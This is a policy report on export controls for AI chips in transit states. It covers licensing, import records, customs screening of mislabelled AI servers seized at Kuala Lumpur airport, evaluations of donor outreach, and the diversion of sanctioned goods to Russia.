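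In Singapore, traders apply for a transit permit at least five working days before the goods arrive. Serbia and Morocco don't require a licence for transit, but officials can prohibit a shipment. Their approach is much less work for a busy port, but it creates no licensing file unless an official intervenes.

Next the government needs a control list. Singapore began with about a third of the items on the four supplier groups' lists and added the rest later, so its office could start small. Each entry has a short code. For example, a code that begins with 4A covers computer hardware, and a 0 as the third character shows that the entry comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement. A state can also add its own items. The Philippine list has an annex for goods the country controls unilaterally, which it now uses for trade with Iran and North Korea. A government could use a similar annex for AI chips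 that the EU list leaves out.

The catch-all control covers goods that the control list misses. In 2023 the Philippines used its catch-all to require a licence for exports of certain servomotors, after motors made in the country turned up in drones in conflict areas. The Philippine catch-all also covers re-export, transit, transshipment and transfers inside the country, whereas the Serbian and Moroccan ones cover only exports. The Philippine office has published a watch list of goods that fall below the control list's technical limits but could still serve a weapons programme. A watch list would also suit AI chips, because a control list that defines them by performance will always miss models slightly below its threshold.

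The state then has to choose an agency to run the licensing system. In Serbia, the defence ministry issued licences until 2005, even though it was also the patron of the state arms factories. A civilian ministry then took over. In Singapore, the customs service now runs the system. Its officers can audit companies, search premises, seize documents and electronic devices, and make arrests, so they don't have to rely only on what traders choose to send them.

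Penalties work best when they rise with the value of the goods. A first offence in Singapore can bring two years in prison and a fine of S$100,000 or three times the value of the goods, whichever is greater. For servers worth S$10 million, the fine could reach S$30 million, while a flat S$100,000 would be a minor business cost. Morocco fines licence holders who fail to keep their documents or file their reports. A chip ledger would need fines like Morocco's, because an inspector who finds a gap in the records may be unable to prove that anyone exported the missing chips.

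Finally, the law has to set how long traders must keep their documents. Serbia requires ten years from the end of each transaction. If a data centre sells a server after two years, an investigator in Serbia would still have eight years to ask for the original documents.

### What made governments act

Singapore passed its export control law quickly and without a proliferation scandal of its own. The attacks of September 2001, the anthrax letters in the United States and the arrest of militants who were planning attacks in Singapore persuaded the government that terrorists might exploit its port. The government also wanted to protect Singapore's reputation as the world's busiest transshipment hub. The trade ministry consulted several hundred companies, partly because it feared that strict controls would drive up traders' costs. It studied the rules of the EU, Hong Kong, Japan and the United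 States but took no outside help with drafting. Parliament debated the bill in November 2002, and the controls began in 2003.

The United Arab Emirates and Malaysia acted after a scandal that involved both countries. In October 2003, German and Italian authorities diverted the *BBC China*, a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya's secret nuclear programme. A Malaysian company had made the parts, and Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network had sent them through Dubai.

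The UAE passed its export control law in August 2007, six months after BIS proposed tighter licensing for a new group of countries with a high risk of diversion. Many observers expected the UAE to be in that group. The Emirati committee that administers the law dates from 2009. Malaysia's parliament passed the Strategic Trade Act in April 2010, days before the prime minister went to a nuclear security summit in Washington, and the permit system started in 2011. Pressure from Washington explains the timing better than technical help does, although American outreach had reached both regions by then.

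The Philippines had the most documented foreign help and took the longest. The EU, Japan and the United States supported its work on a law, which began with consultations between agencies in 2005. Two arrests in the country in 2012 exposed a network supplying nuclear-related goods to a sanctioned state, but the Philippines did not enact the law until November 2015. A committee then spent nearly two years writing the detailed rules, and it took another year to collect the signatures of 14 cabinet members and settle their objections. Controls on exports began in 2020, more than four years after the law was enacted.

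These cases are too few, and the four governments too different, to show how much outreach speeds up the process. But the Philippine delays came largely from disputes between ministries over jurisdiction, which foreign experts can do little to settle.

### One application, from registration to delivery

Suppose a distributor in a transit state wants to re-export the eight-chip server to a data centre abroad. Most of the steps below come from the Philippine procedure that Michel and colleagues describe, and the last comes from Serbia.

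The distributor first registers by sending the office its business permits and the name of the person responsible for compliance. The office has 30 days to decide. It then knows which companies intend to trade in controlled goods and whom to call at each. In Moldova, 87 companies had registered this way by August 2026, according to the Public Services Agency's *Applications for permits* (2026). Such a register misses companies that ignore the law and, if the law does not control imports, data centres that only buy servers.

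The next step is technical classification. The distributor proposes a control list code for the server, and the office checks it. Serbia has a standing group for difficult cases, with experts from the military technical institute and several university faculties. The file now holds a code, a description and a quantity. These identify only a type of machine, so unless the office also asks for serial numbers, nobody can later match the file to a particular server.

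The distributor then submits a statement from the end user. Serbia requires an original certificate, no more than six months old, from an official authority in the buyer's country, with a certified translation. The file then records the user and the purpose, but only as a promise made before delivery, and it may not show who will rent the server's computing power over the internet.

Other ministries then review the application. In Serbia, the defence, foreign and interior ministries and the security service must all consent. If one objects, the government decides, and if two object, the licensing ministry cannot issue the licence. The Philippine office scores each application on a risk matrix. A low score leads to approval on normal terms, a medium score to special conditions, and a high score to review by committees of officials from several departments. The office refuses applications that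 score at the top of the scale. Scoring leaves a record of why officials were worried, unlike a bare yes or no from another ministry.

If the office approves an application, the licence's terms depend on its type. In the Philippines, an individual licence names one end user and lasts two years. A global licence covers several end users or countries for five years, but the company must first have an internal compliance programme, meaning its own procedures for screening customers and keeping records. Registered exporters can also use general licences without a separate application if they keep records and report once a year. Broader licences save honest companies a lot of time, but the office learns less about each shipment, and learns it later.

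The office must also tell customs which licences it has issued. In Singapore, a trader with a bulk permit declares it before handing the cargo to the port operator or the air cargo agent, and this declaration ties the permit to a particular shipment. Where the licensing office and customs keep separate databases, the office may never learn whether a licensed server left the country, or whether an exporter with a licence for 100 servers shipped 60 or all 100.

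The last step in a licence file is proof of delivery. Serbian exporters must report to the ministry within 15 days of the transaction. Serbia's rules also provide for a delivery verification certificate, in which an authority in the destination country confirms that the goods arrived. This certificate is among the most useful documents in the process because it comes from a government and records something that has already happened. But it only confirms arrival, so the file will not show whether the data centre sells the server a year later.

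### The software that donors supply

Licensing produces a lot of paperwork, and donors have long offered software to manage it. In 2008 EXBS was supplying a system called Tracker, but it is unclear which offices, if any, still use it. More recently, the State Department has donated a different system called Stratlink.

Stratlink originated in Estonia. The company Spin TEK built licensing software for the Estonian foreign ministry and then adapted it for Ukraine and Moldova with the ministry and the State Department, according to ERR News' *Estonian IT company develops vital info system for Ukraine, Moldova*. The Moldovan agency confirms that its system was donated by the United States and adapted to Moldovan law. Ukraine has been preparing electronic licensing under EXBS, as WorldECR's *Ukraine introduces e-licensing in state export control system* reports, and the EU has also supported the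 work.

The software can be cheap to buy but expensive to maintain. CE Report's *U.S. to Donate Digital System for Strategic Goods Control to Moldova* puts the value of the Moldovan system at nearly $30,000, with Moldova paying for internal transport and setup. A supplier's *Statement concerning the list of the main deliveries/services performed* lists a €10,800 contract for three months' maintenance in Moldova, more than a third of the system's stated value. A contract for eight months of technical support in Ukraine was worth €70,000. A chip ledger would have similar running costs.

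EXBS offered Sri Lanka the Stratlink licensing system, including its source code, in a grant worth $280,000, according to the Daily Mirror (2023). Until then, officials had issued about 17,000 licences a year, mostly by hand. The cabinet approved the project in January 2023, and the system has been running since 1 January 2025. It stores applications, processing data and licence documents, and logs every action, according to Sri Lanka's Stratlink portal. An auditor could use such a log to see who had altered a record and when.

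In 2025 the office issued 15,178 import and export licences with 104 staff, according to the Department of Imports and Exports Control's *Performance Report* (2026). Most had little to do with weapons. The department issued 2,498 licences for mobile phones and 2,475 for animal feed, under a 1969 law that serves economic and public health aims as well as security. It issued three for used computers, but its list has no category for new ones. Sri Lanka had the software before it had all the rules for strategic goods, because the department was still working on regulations to implement Resolution 1540.

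SEESAC, a regional arms control body in South East Europe, supplies licensing software, as does the United States. It first developed the software in 2009 at the request of Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro and Serbia. SEESAC says the software records import and export licences and produces annual or quarterly reports. According to SEESAC's *Arms Exports Control Software*, one log covers import licences for dual-use goods, and users can search the logs by any field. The Philippine office was testing an online portal for registration and export applications in 2023, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Govt to launch e-licensing portal for military controlled goods* (2023).

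Off-the-shelf licensing software can already record imports. An entry for a chip shipment would show only what a company was permitted to import, so someone would have to add what actually arrived.

### Why goods imported for use at home leave no record

Sri Lanka's system contains import records because the law requires importers to apply for licences. Most export control laws do not require this. Singapore's act, for example, covers goods that leave or pass through the country, and Malaysia's 2025 directive on AI chips does not require import licences either. Under such laws, a company that imports a server and keeps it has no reason to contact the licensing office. Customs will have an import declaration, but the HS code on it may not distinguish an AI server from any other computer.

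Even laws that mention imports often cover only a few goods. Serbia requires import licences only for chemicals on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists. According to its Public Services Agency, Moldova requires an individual authorisation for goods on the control lists of its defence, security and public order authorities. In Estonia, where Stratlink originated, an earlier version of the *Strategic Goods Act* published in Riigi Teataja defined import as bringing in military and defence-related goods, which left out dual-use goods.

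A licensing office learns of some imports when a foreign supplier asks for reassurance. Philippine importers can apply for a "governmental end-use assurance", and Serbia has an international import certificate, a form in which the importer's government confirms to the supplier's government that it knows of a purchase. These documents could be a useful start for a chip record. But they are issued only when someone abroad asks for them, so a record based on them would omit chips that arrived without a licence from the supplier's country.

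To obtain a full record, a government would have to add imports to the transactions that its law controls. Export control is a good reason to do so, since every importer is a potential re-exporter (Paile-Calvo 2021, *Dual-use goods' trade and international control regimes*). Morocco already licenses such imports and provides for a separate import list, which can be shorter than the export list. A host state could copy that design and list only AI chips and the servers that contain them.

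But import licences are slow and unpopular. Ukraine required them for military and dual-use goods, but in December 2022 it suspended the requirement for many components, spare parts and non-lethal items because it needed supplies for the war. It kept its export licensing. The Philippines' 2015 law covers imports, but the country has scheduled import licensing last, for 2028.

A duty to report would be lighter than a licence, because shipments would not have to wait for an official to approve the purchase. Serbia already requires both importers and exporters of controlled goods to report within 15 days of a transaction. A host state could apply the same rule to every import of listed chips and require the importer to give the quantity, the serial numbers and the address of the data centre. It would also have to require a one-off declaration of chips already in the country, because a rule on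 imports would not cover them.

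## How do customs officers find controlled goods in transit?

Customs officers are the officials most likely to come across smuggled goods, because smugglers do not appear in the licence files. The officers may have access to a crate for only a few hours, and they must decide from its papers whether to open it.

### Two seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport

Malaysian customs announced two finds of controlled goods in transit in 2026. On 5 June, officers at Kuala Lumpur International Airport found 72 server units containing advanced AI chips, which had arrived by air in the airport's free trade zone. The goods were worth RM52.9 million, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). The shipment's papers described the servers as "computer components" and listed Malaysia as a transit destination. The servers were due to go on to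 another Asian country. Malaysian law required a permit for this, and the sender had none. Customs announced the seizure on 26 June.

On 15 October, officers found 30 more servers, worth RM49.5 million (about $12 million), in the free trade zone. This time the declaration read "electronic components", according to AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026). The servers came from one Asian country and were bound for another, again without a permit. They were worth about RM1.65 million each, compared with RM735,000 for each unit in June, so they probably held more chips or better ones.

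In both cases customs called in a Malaysian company that had facilitated the shipment. The airport's customs director, Aspalila Ag Tuah, said in October that officials suspected the same network was behind both shipments and had linked it to at least five cases. She would not name the chips' origin or final destination because the investigation was open, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Officials spoke only of "an inspection", so it is unclear whether they found the crates through a tip, a computer alert or luck.

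### From cargo data to detention

Ideally, customs starts assessing air cargo before the aircraft lands, using a summary from the airline or its agent that gives the sender, recipient, weight and a short description. The WCO's guidance on risk has separate indicators for air cargo before, at and after arrival, but for land cargo it has them only at and after arrival. This is consistent with how lorries often reach the border at the same time as their papers.

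Software then compares the data with risk rules. The EXBS-funded *Handbook of best practices for strategic trade control enforcement at ports* (Osborne, 2023) recommends that the licensing body or a central customs office write these rules, because officers at a single port see too little of the trade. A rule combines several indicators, such as the type of goods, the end user, the exporter's record and the risk of diversion. The handbook's warning signs include first-time traders, buyers that are trading companies, cargo that does not suit the buyer's business, and agents who press for a quick release.

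Several of these signs are also common in honest trade in AI servers. A newly founded data centre company is a first-time importer, and distributors are trading companies by definition. Customs can reduce checks on some honest traders through an "authorised economic operator" scheme, which is open to companies with a good compliance record.

An officer then reviews the papers of the flagged shipments. According to Osborne, the officer needs a detailed description of the goods, then has to find out whether they are controlled, and then whether the sender has the right licence. This is harder than looking for drugs, because a controlled server is legal with the right permit, while heroin is almost always illegal. Five days after the June find, the airport's officers discovered 4,760 vape cartridges hidden in computer casings. A test showing methamphetamine in the liquid was enough to make their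 case. With a server, they also had to know which chips were inside, where it was going and whether anyone had a permit for it.

Officers open very few consignments. X-ray scanning would be quicker, but Osborne considers it relatively ineffective for strategic goods because the image rarely shows whether a pump, for example, is controlled. To identify a server, an officer has to open the crate and read the model number.

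An officer who is still unsure can ask an expert for help, which customs services call "reachback". A colleague with more training gives a quick opinion by phone or from photographs. If that is not enough, or if the case may go to court, the licensing authority makes a formal assessment, which takes longer. A quick opinion should be easier to give for AI chips than for much industrial equipment, because the manufacturer publishes what each model can do.

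Customs then releases or detains the goods. To prosecute, it needs a law that makes it an offence to submit a false declaration or to export controlled goods without a licence. Osborne adds that the law should also protect officers from claims for damage and delay. Without that protection, an officer might hesitate to hold up RM50 million of servers on a suspicion.

### Why an HS code does not identify an AI server

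The most obvious input for a risk rule is the HS code on the declaration. Its first six digits are the same worldwide, and countries can add more. But governments designed HS codes for tariffs and trade statistics. McColm, Vas and colleagues point out in *Where there's a will, there's a way* that, with few exceptions, such as nuclear reactors, HS codes and control lists use different categories.

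AI hardware is shipped under at least three groups of customs codes. Bare chips fall under 8542, for integrated circuits. Boards that carry chips often fall under 8473.30, for computer parts and accessories. US customs used that code for a shipment of Nvidia processor boards made for mining cryptocurrency, according to a judgment of the U.S. Court of International Trade (2026). Complete servers usually fall under 8471.50, for processing units.

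None of these codes is specific to AI. In March 2026, U.S. Customs and Border Protection classified one of Nvidia's largest systems, a rack of 18 trays with four AI chips in each, under 8471.50.0150 (*The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement*, 2026). Three days later it gave the same code to an ordinary Dell server (*The tariff classification of a data processing server from Poland*, 2026), and in July to a small computer motherboard (*The tariff classification of a motherboard from China*, 2026). A declaration under this code could therefore cover either 72 of Nvidia's most advanced chips or a part for a desktop computer.

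Customs services try to link customs codes to export control lists with correlation tables like the one Jordan prepared. An officer who looks up 8471.50 can learn that some goods under that code need a licence. Most do not, so a match is only a reason to look more closely. *Rating Correlations Between Customs Codes and Export Control Lists*, a study from the US government's Argonne National Laboratory, calls the tables "linchpins" between the two systems but finds many signs of their limits. Goods may also be controlled when their code is not listed. The Slovenian government warns exporters that EU sanctions may cover an item as a dual-use good even if the sanctions regulation does not list its customs code.

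Narrower customs codes would help officers find controlled goods. The World Customs Organization asked for new Harmonized System categories for some dual-use goods that had been hard to pick out among common ones. Its council approved the categories in June 2019 and they appeared in the 2022 edition, but AI servers still share a code with ordinary servers.

A government can act faster by adding categories to its own tariff. In January 2026 the United States put a 25 per cent duty on a narrow group of AI chips. It could not define them by HS code alone, so it took three codes and added limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth, according to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* (2026). Importers whose goods share those codes but fall outside the limits declare them under a different tariff line. If the importer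 tells the truth, customs officers can therefore tell from the declaration whether a server contains these chips. But the duty applies only to goods entering the US market, so the extra line would not reveal a server in transit.

### Why customs knows less about transit cargo

Import duty depends on the type, value and origin of the goods, so customs has a reason to demand these details from importers and check them. It usually charges no duty on goods in transit, so it lacks that reason to ask about them. McColm and colleagues report that transit and transshipment countries often have very limited access to shipping information, or receive it at very short notice. Even when the data arrive, the technical specifications that determine whether an item is controlled tend to be in other documents.

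Free zones have a similar effect. A server that leaves the zone for another country owes no import duty, so customs loses no revenue if its description is wrong.

The companies are also harder to check. Transit papers may name a sender and a recipient who are both abroad, with no local tax records and no premises that local officers can visit. Osborne suggests auditing companies after shipment, when nobody is waiting for the cargo, but this requires a company that local officers can reach. In Malaysia's two cases, that company was the local firm that had handled the shipment.

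Priorities and law explain some of the gap. According to Osborne, many customs services have traditionally paid more attention to imports than exports, especially to alcohol and tobacco, which bring in excise duty. Officers' power to inspect or seize controlled goods in transit depends on national law. If a private company runs the port, the state also needs a contract that guarantees access to the cargo data.

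### What a risk rule can find

A hypothetical example shows why data quality matters so much. Suppose customs at a hub airport receives 100,000 declarations a month, and 50 of them hide AI servers. A risk rule catches 80 per cent of those 50, or 40 shipments, but also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 99,950, or about 2,000. Officers then have about 2,040 flagged shipments, of which 40 contain AI servers.

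They have time to open 200. If they choose at random from the list, they will find about four:

200 × 40 ÷ 2,040 ≈ 3.9

The other 46 shipments get through. The rule missed ten of them, and 36 were on the list but nobody opened them. The rule is still very useful, because if the officers chose 200 shipments at random from all 100,000, they would find about one hidden shipment every ten months.

The table shows what happens if the rule changes while the officers still open 200 shipments a month.

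| Rule | Hidden shipments flagged | Innocent shipments flagged | Hidden shipments found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: catches 80%, wrongly flags 2% | 40 | 2,000 | 4 |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 2% | 50 | 2,000 | 5 |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.2% | 40 | 200 | 33 |
| Poor transit data: catches 40%, wrongly flags 5% | 20 | 5,000 | fewer than 1 |

A rule that misses no hidden shipments adds only one find a month, because those shipments are still mixed in with 2,000 innocent ones. Opening twice as many crates under the original rule would raise the monthly total to eight. Cutting false alarms by nine-tenths would raise it to 33 with the same staff. Sparse data, which transit states often receive, would lower the total to less than one.

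Better data reduce false alarms by letting officers clear legitimate shipments without opening them. Officers can give less attention to a declaration that matches a valid licence. They can also check whether the cargo's weight fits its description and whether the company is on a list of those customs already knows. Document review also helps officers clear shipments, but it takes time. At 15 minutes each, 2,040 files a month would take about 510 hours, the work of roughly three full-time officers.

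Donors have begun to pay for this kind of improvement. In *Advancing Existing Baltics IT Tools for Customs*, a call that closed in March 2023, the U.S. Department of State offered $234,074 of EXBS money for software and training in Latvia or Estonia. The whole budget was less than the value of one of the servers that Malaysia seized in October. The Baltic customs agencies had plenty of data, but many lacked the tools to clean and search them. The software had to combine data from several sources, check company names against sanctions lists, and remain usable without a paid subscription.

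Screening rules soon go out of date because smugglers change their habits. The June shipment in Kuala Lumpur was described as "computer components" and the October one as "electronic components", so a rule that searched for the exact June wording would have missed the October shipment. Osborne advises customs services to keep their screening methods secret, even from partner countries, so a donor that pays for targeting software may never learn how well the rules work.

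### Training officers to recognise the goods

The WCO runs the main international training programme for this work, with money from EXBS since 2013 and from Canada since 2019. It began after several customs services told a WCO meeting in 2012 that they were struggling to enforce strategic trade controls. The WCO first assesses how developed a country's system is. It starts with senior managers if procedures barely exist, and trains frontline officers to identify goods if the procedures already work.

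The WCO cannot teach everyone itself, so it accredits customs officers as trainers. By about 2021 it had more than 150 fully or partly accredited trainers from over 50 countries, according to McColm and colleagues, who work for the organisation. In Pakistan, one officer attended an accreditation workshop in June 2016. By the end of 2018, the country had trained 299 frontline officers, 83 managers and 1,232 importers and customs brokers. It had also set up a central unit to improve its risk rules and support officers in the field.

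The courses are mostly about weapons of mass destruction. Slides that Indonesian Customs used in 2021 list eight groups of goods, including chemicals, explosives, metals, and nuclear and radioactive materials. An AI server would come under "electronics and electrical equipment". The WCO's *Strategic Trade Control Enforcement Programme (STCE)* lists online modules on chemicals, dual-use materials and dual-use equipment, but none specifically on computing hardware. Its printed guide describes strategic goods by HS chapter, and the 2023 edition added new ones, according to the WCO's *The updated 2023 version of the STCE Implementation Guide is available* (2024). A module on AI chips would be fairly easy to add. Officers would need photographs of the main servers and boards, a list of model numbers and someone to call.

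The WCO also tests what officers have learned. In its Cosmo operations, customs services look for suspicious shipments of strategic goods and exchange information over an encrypted system. The first operation, in 2014, involved 89 countries, and the second, in 2018, involved 114. Afterwards many participants said that the courses had helped, but countries also reported lacking fast, reliable expert advice, adequate laws or good risk management. The same problems came up in 2020, when ten South East Asian countries held their own operation.

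Malaysia had hosted a national WCO workshop by October 2019, according to WCO's *Compliance and Enforcement*. That was more than six years before the airport seizures, and customs officers change posts, so any link between the workshop and the seizures is a guess.

### What seizures reveal about the traffic

The seizures in Kuala Lumpur show that someone was moving AI servers through the airport under false descriptions. They also show that Malaysian officers can recognise such servers and have grounds to seize them under the permit rule.

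The five linked cases are weak evidence of how many servers got through. The number of seizures depends on how much smuggling there is and what share customs catches, and neither is known. If officers caught half of all attempts, five cases would imply about ten attempts. If they caught 8 per cent, as in the example above, there would have been about 60. A rise in seizures could mean that smuggling had increased or that officers were catching a larger share.

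Even the total value is uncertain. Aspalila said the five cases involved seizures worth more than RM100 million, but the two that customs publicised total RM102.4 million. Either the other three were small or her figure was a loose minimum.

Customs could estimate the traffic in hidden servers by opening a random sample of transit shipments, whether or not the rule had flagged them. But hidden servers are so rare in the example that officers would have to open about 10,000 crates to find five. Sampling only computer equipment would require fewer inspections, though it would miss servers declared as something else. McColm and colleagues argue that seizures and prosecutions are not enough to measure success. They would also count administrative penalties, shipments that officers prevented from leaving and cases that officers referred to the licensing authority. Those figures would describe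 customs' work more fully, but they would still leave out violations that nobody noticed.

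## Has outreach made transit states better at stopping diversion?

Donors fund outreach to change a partner country's laws, its licensing offices and what its officials do, so that fewer goods reach forbidden users. They can easily count new laws and offices, and they can count licences and seizures if the country publishes them, but nobody can count the shipments that smugglers decided not to send.

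Most official evaluations of outreach cover laws, offices and how the money was managed. The best evidence on diversion comes from trade statistics since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, but the economists who compile them are not trying to evaluate outreach.

### What the official evaluations measured

In 2004 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) rated EXBS "Effective", its highest rating. According to OMB's *Export Control Assistance*, the assessment was a questionnaire on the programme's purpose, planning, management and results, with evidence cited for each answer. EXBS scored 100 per cent on the first three sections and 80 per cent on results. It lost the other 20 points on a question comparing it with similar programmes, which was marked "not applicable" because there were none.

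The programme judged its long-term success by the number of partner countries whose controls met international standards and by the time it took to deliver training and equipment. Neither measures diversion. Much of the evidence consisted of the State Department's own plans and procedures. The main outside evidence came from the University of Georgia's Center for International Trade and Security, which assessed each partner's export control system in 2003 and was due to repeat the assessment every other year. These assessments can show that a country's laws and procedures have improved, but not how much is still diverted.

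Some of the answers now look generous. The Office of Management and Budget credited the programme with substantial progress towards international standards in ten places, including Kyrgyzstan, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates, but the UAE did not pass its export control law until three years later.

Another possible sign of success is that twelve countries, including Estonia and Cyprus, had graduated from the programme by fiscal year 2007, meaning they met its standards and no longer received help. But all twelve joined the European Union in 2004 or 2007 and had to adopt its export control rules anyway, so their graduation is weak evidence of what American help achieved by itself.

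The State Department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) was much more critical in April 2015, when it published an audit of EXBS spending in Jordan, Mexico and Morocco during fiscal years 2012 and 2013. According to the OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress*, headquarters staff had kept incomplete files, had not required key reports from contractors and had bought equipment that the partner country could not use. As a result, they could not be sure that the awards were meeting their performance indicators. Programme staff abroad did better, having monitored activities and donated equipment as required in two of the three countries.

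The auditors mostly recommended administrative changes. The State Department OIG's *AUD-SI-15-23-02* called for checks that grant files were complete, *AUD-SI-15-23-07* for central records of the whole programme, and *AUD-SI-15-23-08* for EXBS advisers to monitor the use of donated equipment. The OIG lists all three recommendations as implemented. They should help the State Department find out whether a partner still has and uses donated equipment such as an X-ray machine, but a machine in daily use may still miss most smuggled goods.

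Five months later the OIG audited a related State Department programme, on global threat reduction, and could not tell how far it was achieving its goals. The programme's indicators counted outputs, such as the number of activities a grantee had carried out, although the department had recently introduced new indicators. Monitoring was still a concern in the OIG's *Audit of the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation Administration of Assistance* (2024), which examined help to Ukraine and neighbouring countries after the invasion from the bureau that then ran EXBS. The bureau had administered more than $82 million in under a year, and the auditors recommended better risk assessments and monitoring.

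No independent evaluation of EU P2P's effect on diversion appears to be public, so the available evidence comes from the programme's own reports. For example, the European Commission says the programme helped Cambodia write a national assessment of the risk that money for weapons programmes passes through the country. This is useful work, but it comes several steps before setting up a licensing office, and further still before stopping a shipment.

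A fuller evaluation might find that outreach teaches officials new skills more reliably than it changes how their ministries work. Canada's foreign ministry, Global Affairs Canada, evaluated its own security capacity-building programmes, which cover more than export controls. It found strong results in skills, knowledge and awareness, and "some notable examples" of change in how institutions worked.

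### Scoring a country's controls

In 2024, when the programme had been running for 25 years, EXBS asked six students at American University in Washington to find out how to measure effective border security. Caune, Flynn and colleagues (2024) consulted eleven specialists for *How to Measure Effective Border Security*. One of them, from a US national laboratory, said that no single measure would be enough.

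They suggested using several measures together. The best known for export controls is the Peddling Peril Index, published by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group. It compares countries on their international commitments, legislation, ability to monitor and detect trade, and enforcement. The World Customs Organization has performance indicators for customs targeting and detection. Governments also report on how they carry out Resolution 1540, though Caune and colleagues warn that these reports may not always be truthful.

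If an index gives points for legislation, a country's score rises when a foreign adviser helps it pass a law, whether or not the law reduces diversion. Scores for detection and enforcement are more informative, but a customs service that can find controlled machines may have no instructions to look for them.

Public evidence is also scarce where it would be most useful. The students looked for cases in South East Asia, the Middle East and North Africa, where many of the big transshipment hubs are, and found that many of the examples had no public reports.

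### Russia's imports after 2022

After the invasion of Ukraine, the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan and others restricted exports to Russia of 50 types of goods that its arms industry needs, including integrated circuits, bearings and computer-controlled machine tools. They call these "common high priority items". The restrictions gave Russian buyers a strong reason to obtain these goods through third countries, several of which had received American or European outreach for years.

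These goods are easier to follow than AI servers because the governments defined the list by six-digit HS codes, which also appear in trade statistics. Russia no longer publishes detailed figures, so researchers at the KSE Institute in Kyiv add up what other countries report sending there. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) found in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* that the value of Russia's imports of priority goods had fallen by more than half for an extended period, even though its arms factories needed more of them. Direct exports from the countries that imposed the controls had almost disappeared. China's share of the trade rose from 25–30 per cent before the war to about 75 per cent.

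The controls therefore made a large difference overall, but the transit states' contribution is much harder to determine. Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026) say in an earlier edition of the tracker that the method almost certainly undercounts the trade. The countries that report usually account for 97–98 per cent of Russia's total imports, but some of the missing ones are important for diversion. The UAE publishes no trade figures by product, and when that edition appeared in April 2026, Kazakhstan's most recent detailed figures were for February 2024.

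Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan drew early attention because they belong to a customs union with Russia and Belarus. By May 2023, exports from the EU and Britain to the three countries had risen sharply, especially of sanctioned products (Javorcik, 2023). The three were also selling more of these products to Russia. The new flows equalled only 5 to 10 per cent of the fall in direct exports to Russia, though the share was rising and was already very high for dozens of products. Kazakhstan's exports of priority goods to Russia grew by more than 400 per cent in 2022, according to The Odessa Journal.

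Georgia is outside the customs union, and the available figures for it are much cruder. Voronoi, a site that publishes charts, compares EU exports of all goods in 2021 with those in the year to September 2025. Exports to Russia fell from €89 billion to €30 billion, while exports to Georgia, Armenia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and three other former Soviet states rose from €15.5 billion to €32.2 billion. If every euro of the increase had gone on to Russia, it would have replaced about 28 per cent of the loss:

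(32.2 − 15.5) ÷ (89 − 30) ≈ 0.28

The true share must be lower, since these countries also buy European goods for themselves.

By July 2026, Risinger and Hilgenstock saw little evidence that priority goods once bound directly for Russia were going through the customs union on a large scale, but they found suspicious increases in particular products. For example, exports of network equipment to the union's members other than Russia rose, with Sweden, the United States and Latvia as the main sources.

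Nobody can reliably say how many priority goods reach Russia through Türkiye and the UAE. Both countries import so many for ordinary reasons that the KSE researchers cannot separate out those sent on to Russia. An earlier investigation by their institute found that about 5 per cent of Russia's imports of priority goods came from the UAE in 2023.

### What the envoys asked for

Western governments wanted these states to stop the resale of the most sensitive goods. The EU's sanctions envoy, David O'Sullivan, delivered that message in Kyrgyzstan's capital, Bishkek, where he said neighbouring Kazakhstan had taken "significant" steps. The European Commission reportedly complained in an internal document that Kyrgyzstan had not done enough despite repeated requests. According to the document, Kyrgyz imports of priority goods from the EU had risen by almost 800 per cent since the war began, and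 exports from Kyrgyzstan to Russia had risen by 1,200 per cent.

On 23 April 2026 the EU made its first use of its anti-circumvention tool, which lets it restrict exports of particular goods to a third country. According to the legal guide *Sanctions 2026* (Chambers, 2026), the EU accused Kyrgyzstan of a "systematic and persistent failure" to stop certain goods from reaching Russia, including machine tools and telecommunications equipment that Russian factories use to make drones and missiles.

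This is consistent with the finding that little moved through the customs union, because a few hundred machine tools are a small part of Russia's imports. They can still be very valuable to a drone factory.

Kazakhstan has taken steps against diversion, including a system for tracking goods. But a watchdog group's report found that flows of "some" priority goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan increased in 2025, according to IntelliNews' *New report documents how Central Asian states abet Russian sanctions-busting* (2026).

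Kyrgyzstan is an awkward case for outreach because EXBS had reported substantial progress there by 2004, but the country's customs union with Russia has removed customs controls between members. A Kyrgyz officer who can recognise a controlled machine tool may never see the lorry that takes one to Russia. Some goods probably never reach Kyrgyzstan, because lorries from Europe can unload in Russia on the way.

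### Pressure, profit and training

The fastest change in the data came in India. Risinger and colleagues track its exports to Russia of one group of priority goods, which includes electronic components, navigation equipment and digital cameras. These exports averaged between $1 million and $10 million a month in 2023. They reached $69 million in June 2024 and $137 million in August, then fell to $7 million in September.

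The change was too fast for a training course to have caused it. A more likely cause is a letter that the US deputy Treasury secretary, Wally Adeyemo, reportedly sent to the Indian Banks' Association in July, warning of consequences for banks that handled payments for sensitive goods going to Russia. An executive order of December 2023 had given the Treasury power to punish foreign banks for doing so. Trade still rose in the month after the letter, perhaps because orders were already under way, and Risinger and colleagues think that Indian and Russian efforts to balance their trade also played a part.

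Banks elsewhere reacted to the same threat. Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that Russian companies faced delays in paying through banks in Türkiye, the UAE and China, and sometimes could not pay at all. Some then turned to small banks that did not mind losing access to the American market. This kind of pressure works even where customs is weak, because a dealer who cannot make the payment cannot buy the goods.

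Malaysia's exports of priority goods to Russia peaked at $20 million in August 2024, then fell to less than $1 million a month for most of 2025. Malaysia, a long-standing outreach partner, had its permit system during both the rise and the fall, so the system alone explains neither. Thailand, another long-standing partner, exported a record $32 million of these goods to Russia in February 2025, the latest month it had reported by the April edition.

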